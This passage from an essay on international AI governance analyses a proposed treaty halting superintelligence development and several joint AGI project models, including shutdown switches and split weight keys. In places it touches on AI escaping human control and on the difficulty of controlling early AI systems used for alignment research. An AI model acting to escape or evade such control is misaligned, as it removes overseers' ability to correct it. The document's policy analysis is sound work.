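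Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would give more protection, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They accept a short breakout time because they expect that strong inspections and a credible threat will make up for it.

States that never join could catch up while members pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China, without global enforcement, would gain perhaps two years before another country did. Members would therefore refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors could monitor it. Most governments would have a good reason to join,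 because membership would be the only dependable way to own advanced chips. These restrictions would work less well against a country that already had enough chips, especially if forbidden research leaked and let it do more with them.

### A coalition that abuses its powers

If trade restrictions and sanctions fail, members may sabotage or bomb a project, even if its owner has not joined the treaty. These "Protective Actions", as the draft calls them, must do no more than is necessary and end once the danger is over. They must also be a last resort, except in emergencies. The attacker must publish its reasons and may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

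Under the draft, a single member may attack on what it considers credible evidence, without anyone's prior approval, which brings back the unilateralist's curse. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and because it needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Requiring a vote before any non-emergency attack would reduce the risk of a mistaken one, but it would also let an ally of a cheating state veto the attack.

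The legal basis for applying these rules to countries that never agreed to them is also weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack.

The two Council members could abuse their position without bombing anyone, by refusing to approve other countries' training runs or by lowering the limits for everyone else while making exceptions for themselves. A larger Council would make this harder, especially if it included countries with little AI industry. But if every member had a veto, the Council might become unable to act.

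### The cost of a long halt

The strongest case against a halt is that superintelligence might do enormous good. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of waiting would lose 6 million lives. If waiting would also lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would save 400 million of the 8 billion people now alive, on average. A halt of up to about 67 years would then save more lives than it lost. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, the limit would be about 13 years. The calculation leaves out future generations. Counting them would favour a longer halt if extinction would prevent them from existing.

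Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would sacrifice benefits, impose costs on industry and give up America's technological lead. They answer that people would keep today's models and could still develop specialised ones. A halt would also give governments time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, so someone who doubts that AI will escape human control might still support a halt.

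A shorter or later pause would have smaller drawbacks. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and because more chips and secret facilities would make a later agreement harder to verify. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Some companies hope to finish alignment research sooner by having AI do it. That would require an early system that was already trustworthy or that people could safely control, and Scher and colleagues think developers could not be confident of either.

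Many people would object to a system that tracks chips, monitors researchers and limits what they may publish. A government could use the same powers against political opponents. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal authority, transparency and international oversight as safeguards, and argue that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave as few as one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. That argument is convincing only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive fairly soon, because if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger.

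The halt could also become permanent by default. The conditions for ending it might include a many-year record of solving alignment problems, broad agreement that the solutions work, and a cautious development project under global supervision. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and say that leaders could choose a shorter halt later. But both Council members must consent to relaxing the agreement, so one government could keep the halt in force after the other thought the danger had passed. An automatic vote on renewal every ten years would make a permanent halt less likely, but it would also tell every member when a race might start, so they could prepare for it.

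### Political support

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major changes in global institutions need a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He grants that governments sometimes act quickly without a war, as they did to protect the ozone layer, but sees no similar consensus on AI. He also notes that fear of AI hacking was beginning to change attitudes in mid-2026, after the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

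*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, partly because verification is impossible and newcomers can enter the field easily. Both claims seem too strong for large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can count. They would become more accurate if better algorithms let a small team do the same work on a few machines.

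Since a full agreement is out of reach, Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path towards one. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication, exchange confidential lists of data centres each year, and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps, and other countries would join as the system developed.

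In late 2026 the two governments were still near the beginning of this path. Their new incident channel could provide some of the communication, but neither the channel nor their understanding about military decisions limits training. The United States still opposes global governance of AI, while China wants the United Nations at the centre of it, so China would have to explain to the other countries it wants to include why it had accepted a two-member Council.

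Support for a prohibition has come more from individuals than from governments. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". US Representative Yassamin Ansari has also called for a ban. The draft agreement would meet the statement's demand for a ban, but it has no procedure for finding out whether the public wants the ban lifted.

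## An AGI project owned by several countries

Several countries could end a race to build superintelligence by agreeing to a halt, or by building advanced AI together and forbidding anyone to build it outside their joint project. As long as the members of a joint project kept to the rules, no single company or government could decide alone what to build or deploy. Governments tried and failed to bring nuclear technology under this kind of control in 1946, but had more success with communications satellites in 1964.

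### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up if other countries accepted an International Atomic Development Authority. His speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) proposed that the Authority own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives, so that it would know at least as much as anyone trying to cheat.

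According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch expected this to make inspection fairly simple because any uranium enrichment plant run by a country, rather than by the Authority, would be a violation. If countries could run their own plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for.

Baruch also wanted to spread the Authority's plants around the world. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, the American study on which he based his plan, recommended this in the hope that the great powers would be roughly balanced if the system collapsed. But a country could seize the plants on its own soil. Baruch thought a country that did might have a bomb within 12 months, compared with several years if it started from nothing.

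The order of the steps favoured the United States. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would release its secrets in stages, and would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the whole system was working. It could therefore learn where Soviet uranium was and then abandon the plan with little loss, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

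The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. That would have disarmed the United States before it had any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

Inspection was just as difficult, because any system thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how Stalin agreed that November to propose permanent inspection bodies, but only within the UN Security Council system, where he had a veto. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of its own violations. Several American critics thought the veto mattered little, because if a great power broke the treaty, the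 others could respond as they wished, including by going to war, whatever the Council decided.

On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals still needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could block. By early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

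A better plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether joint ownership can work between countries that want it. It is better evidence that timing matters, because once one country had the weapon and the other did not, every possible first step left one of them exposed.

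### Intelsat

The United States could have built a global satellite system alone. It had a large technological lead, and COMSAT, a company that Congress created for the purpose in 1962, raised $200 million from investors. But the government wanted partners. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar, it was losing the space race and needed a success that would impress poorer countries, which the Soviet Union was also courting. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries.

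In August 1964, the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to create Intelsat. Each member's investment and votes were proportional to its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, partly because the formula counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. The rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

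Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% of the vote from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block these decisions forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

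Intelsat's members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions and technical data. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if the price and quality were competitive. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The Europeans accepted American control of Intelsat because they could not build a rival system and because the United States promised to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink. Talks began in 1969. The resulting agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. They also required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979 and made it easier for members to set up regional satellite systems. These systems and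 fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes accept terms under which it later loses its majority. But a large lead in AI might give a country the power to refuse at renegotiation, which satellites did not give the United States. Armed forces also kept their own satellite systems, so the members never had to share control of their most sensitive technology.

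### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) applies the model to AI. He admits that many of the details are surely wrong, but he includes them, even a draft treaty, to give others something concrete to criticise. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than any that would happen otherwise.

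The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are part of the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite making most of the best chips, because MacAskill wants China to be able to join later. He concedes that such a small group is unjust to most of the world but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one country.

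Members would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved them and could check that they did not produce models able to automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. It could fail to prevent AI research from being automated, since Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research seven months after MacAskill published his proposal. The project could lower the limit, but would have to do so before developers trained models able to automate the research.

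### Counting the votes

MacAskill divides ownership of the project as follows.

| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States could make these alone, and the other owners could never outvote it, because together they would hold at most 48% of the votes. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes, so the United States would need another 14.7 points from the other owners, or 31% of their 48. Intelsat's first rules were similar, in that the United States needed 12.5 of the 39.9 points that others held, which is also 31%.

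If all the other founders sided with the United States, the total would be 67% of the vote, a third of a point above the threshold. If even one refused, the United States would probably need an outside investor's support.

Shares that companies own carry no votes, which creates a problem if the project counts only voting shares. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, exactly two thirds, and could make every major decision alone. If the 10% reserved for countries in good standing also carried no votes, this would happen once companies bought 12 points. The simplest solution is to require 66.7% of all shares, so that non-voting shares count as not in favour.

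MacAskill's summary adds a second condition for major decisions, the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but his draft treaty leaves it out. Without this condition, a single rich country that bought 15 points could join the United States in rewriting the treaty against the wishes of all eight other founders, whereas with it the United States would need at least five of them to agree.

The United States could give up some votes without losing its protection against being outvoted.

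| American share | Extra points needed for a simple majority | Extra points needed for two thirds | Could the others reach two thirds without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | None | 14.7 | No |
| 40% | Just over 10 | 26.7 | No |
| 30% | Just over 20 | 36.7 | Yes |

If the United States held 40% of the votes, the limit that Intelsat adopted in 1973, it would need allies to pass ordinary decisions but could still block any major one.

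### Which decisions need which majority

MacAskill's list of major decisions includes the choice of developer, limits on the values developers give the AI, the deployment of a model, the publication of its weights, enforcement, and changes to the treaty. He leaves everything else to a simple majority. This makes sense for budgets and routine research, where speed is useful and members can correct mistakes.

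Stopping a deployment should be easier than starting one. Stopping isn't on MacAskill's list of decisions that need a two-thirds majority, so the United States could keep a model running over the objections of every other member. Adding it to the list would make stopping even harder. The required majority should instead depend on the direction of the change, as in Weitzman's voting rule for geoengineering. The following rules would do this.

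| Decision | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Budgets, purchases and routine research | Simple majority of votes |
| A much larger training run, a new deployment, or the values a model should follow | Two thirds of votes and six of the nine founders |
| Publishing weights or changing the treaty | The same, confirmed by a second vote six months later |
| A pause of up to 30 days | Any three founders |
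| A longer pause | Five founders, whatever their share of the votes |
| Whether a member has broken the rules | Two thirds of votes, with the accused member excluded |

The last rule deals with the dispute that divided Baruch and Gromyko. Under MacAskill's terms, the United States could veto a finding against itself. If its votes did not count, the others would need 32 of their 48 points. But as Baruch's critics warned in 1946, a finding would not force so powerful a member to comply, so the members would also need some physical control over the project.

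### Dividing the weights and the computers

Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the machines once they had produced AGI.

The number of founders needed to use the switch matters. Suppose each of the nine has a 5% chance per year of trying to shut the project down by mistake, independently of the others. If any one founder can shut it down alone, there is a 37% chance of a mistaken shutdown each year. If it takes three, the chance falls below 1%. Now suppose the United States seizes the project and each of the other eight has an 80% chance of responding. At least three would respond more than 99% of the time. Requiring three would therefore prevent most mistaken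 shutdowns and still deter a seizure, unless the United States could disable the switch first.

MacAskill would also encrypt the weights, if this is technically feasible, and split the key so that two thirds of the founders had to agree to unlock them. A standard cryptographic method can split a key into nine parts so that any six can rebuild it, while five reveal nothing. If each government held one part, a spy would have to steal from six governments, and the project could still unlock the weights after losing three parts.

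The arrangement has two weaknesses. The other eight founders could never outvote the United States, but six of them could unlock the weights without it, so American negotiators would probably demand that unlocking always require their part of the key. Splitting the key also protects the weights only in storage. Computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy it then. Chips that keep the weights encrypted outside a protected processor could help, but the members would have to trust the chips' manufacturer.

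### Benefits for countries outside the project

Countries could stay outside the project and still share in its profits. To be in good standing, a country would have to refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members, and show that it had not trained a model above the limit without permission. In return, it would receive part of the 10% reserve, access to some of the project's models and the right to trade in products made with AI. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all trade related to AI.

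Half of the reserve would go to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. If the project earned a trillion dollars a year and about 195 countries qualified, each country would receive about $256 million, plus $6 per inhabitant. Iceland would get about $650 per person and India a little over $6. Poor countries with large populations would receive more if more than half of the reserve were distributed in proportion to population.

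China would receive around $9 billion a year on the same assumptions. It seems unlikely to give up its own AI programme for that, even if the project's profits were several times larger. It could also join as an investor, but even buying every share on sale would leave it about ten percentage points short of being able to block a major decision. The Soviet Union had a similar worry in 1946. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised its delegation, expected any international atomic authority to be "in reality, probably… American".

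The promise about sovereignty might matter more to China than the money. But the members could break that promise once they had a large enough lead, which is the commitment problem again. China would have more reason to believe them if it held one of the switches, but the United States would then have to trust China not to stop a project it was losing to.

### Shares in private developers

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a model closer to the present system. Private companies would build AGI, and people and governments anywhere could buy their shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host country, presumably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one leading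 company or several.

He argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the company's independence, and would let rival states share in the profits without racing. The model could start immediately, since several AI developers and many of their suppliers already sell shares to the public.

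Ownership would still be very unequal. Bostrom measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. By this measure, the stock market spreads ownership more equally than nationalisation would. The comparison treats a citizen's stake in a government project like a private share, although governments also spend money on foreigners and shareholders usually don't.

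Shareholders' voting power can also differ from their share of the profits. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose 90% of the shares are in the first class, held by the public, 9% are in the second and 1% are in the third. Owners of the third class would receive 1% of the profits but cast 85% of the votes, while the public would receive 90% of the profits and cast less than 8% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders and governments would have a strong incentive to keep the shares with the most votes for themselves.

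The larger weakness is that the host government can still block a product or stop development. Shares in Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running for foreign customers in June 2026, because the order came from the Commerce Department. Bostrom proposes placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises, and perhaps letting a group of countries jointly disable important hardware. With these additions, his model would begin to resemble MacAskill's, except that governments would not have votes.

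### How the models compare

Two other models often come up in this debate. The first is a purely national project like the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The second is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote and researchers publish their results.

| | National project | MacAskill's joint project | Open investment | CERN-style laboratory |
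|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Can slow down if it is far ahead, but gives rivals reason to race | Can slow down if no serious rival remains outside | Depends on the host's rules; several companies may still race | Many outside experts can check the work, but rivals can copy it |
| Power | One government | Nine governments, one with a majority | The host government and the largest voting shareholders | Spread most evenly among members |
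| Speed | Quick decisions | Quick routine decisions, slower major ones | Quick decisions and no treaty to negotiate | Slow decisions if many states must agree |
| Security against theft | One government can set strict rules | State protection, but more countries and staff to watch | Depends on each company | Poor if it publishes its methods |
| Why the leading country would join | It keeps full control | Money, skilled staff, chips and fewer threats | It gives up little | Few reasons, since it would lose control |

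CERN is a poor model for an AGI project. Physicists can publish findings about particles with little risk, but a laboratory that published the methods or weights of its best model would make them permanently available to everyone. MacAskill also considered a global project under the United Nations. He thinks it would be more legitimate than his own proposal and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

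The safety argument for a joint project depends on its lead over rivals. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a rival that could not get more chips would need about one year to match a training run three times as large as its own, and about two years to match one ten times as large. The project could use that time to test its models or pause. Larger runs would also bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because he values the ability to stop at crucial moments more than a later start. This trade-off is a bad one if members use the lead to go faster, or if someone steals the weights and erases the lead.

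The greatest obstacle is getting the leading country to want to take part. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, so an offer to share the cost would help persuade it. Partners could also promise the project the first supply of advanced chips and let their best researchers join it. If the United States went ahead alone, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, or sell to China. He admits these threats look far-fetched today, but thinks they would become credible if governments believed that superintelligence was close and that being left out might make them powerless.

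American policy in 2026 shows little sign of that bargain. The US government restricted even its allies' access to Mythos, and the White House's science director rejected any move towards global governance. Bostrom's model requires much less of the United States, so it is more likely to happen but less useful as a restraint. MacAskill wants people to work out the details of a joint project now in case a crisis suddenly changes political opinion, as it did for nuclear energy in 1945.

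### One project in place of several

A joint project could reduce the number of actors able to make a dangerous decision alone from several to one, but that actor's decisions would be harder to reverse. Today a rival can expose a company's mistakes, and customers can leave it. If nine governments owned the only project and banned all others, nobody outside could build an alternative. The owners and every country in good standing would also earn money from the monopoly, which would give most of the world's governments a reason to keep it.

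Whether one project is safer than several depends on what happens when a system fails. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of building a superintelligence with a serious hidden flaw, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five systems is flawed, but only a 0.001% chance that all of them are. One project with the same 10% risk is much safer than five if a single flawed system would be a catastrophe, but five are safer if sound systems could contain a flawed one. In practice, developers copy each other's methods and would make some of the same mistakes, which weakens the case for five. A single project could get part of the benefit of diversity by hiring two companies to build separate systems and test each other's work.

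One reply to the objection is to make the arrangement temporary. MacAskill's treaty is interim, like Intelsat's first agreements, and members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years could be far too long. Intelsat took about four years to negotiate and ratify its permanent agreements, but satellite technology was changing slowly. If automated research accelerated as in the earlier example, one member could gain a large lead within months and would then have little reason to accept a smaller share. A better deadline would come before AGI. For example, each much larger training run could require a new vote by the founders.

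The draft also doesn't specify what would happen if members missed the deadline. If the old terms simply continued, the United States could keep its 52% by refusing every new proposal. If the whole treaty lapsed, the ban on outside training would end too. The default should remove the powers that are most dangerous to keep and leave the restraints in place. For instance, the American share could automatically fall to 40% and the project could lose its authority to train larger models, while the limits on outside training continued until members agreed on new terms. The United States would then have a reason to negotiate, though it might refuse to join on such terms.

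The other reply is distributed control. A sunset clause needs it, because a promise to give up power is worth little if one member already controls all the computers and weights. The switches and divided keys would have to be working before the project trained its most capable models. They would protect the members from each other better than they would protect anyone else, since nine governments that agreed to abuse the project would hold every switch. Giving some of the switches to countries outside the founding group would reduce that danger. It would also give those countries a say, which the reserve's few dollars per person do not. But each additional holder could shut the project down by mistake, or threaten to do so to demand a larger share.
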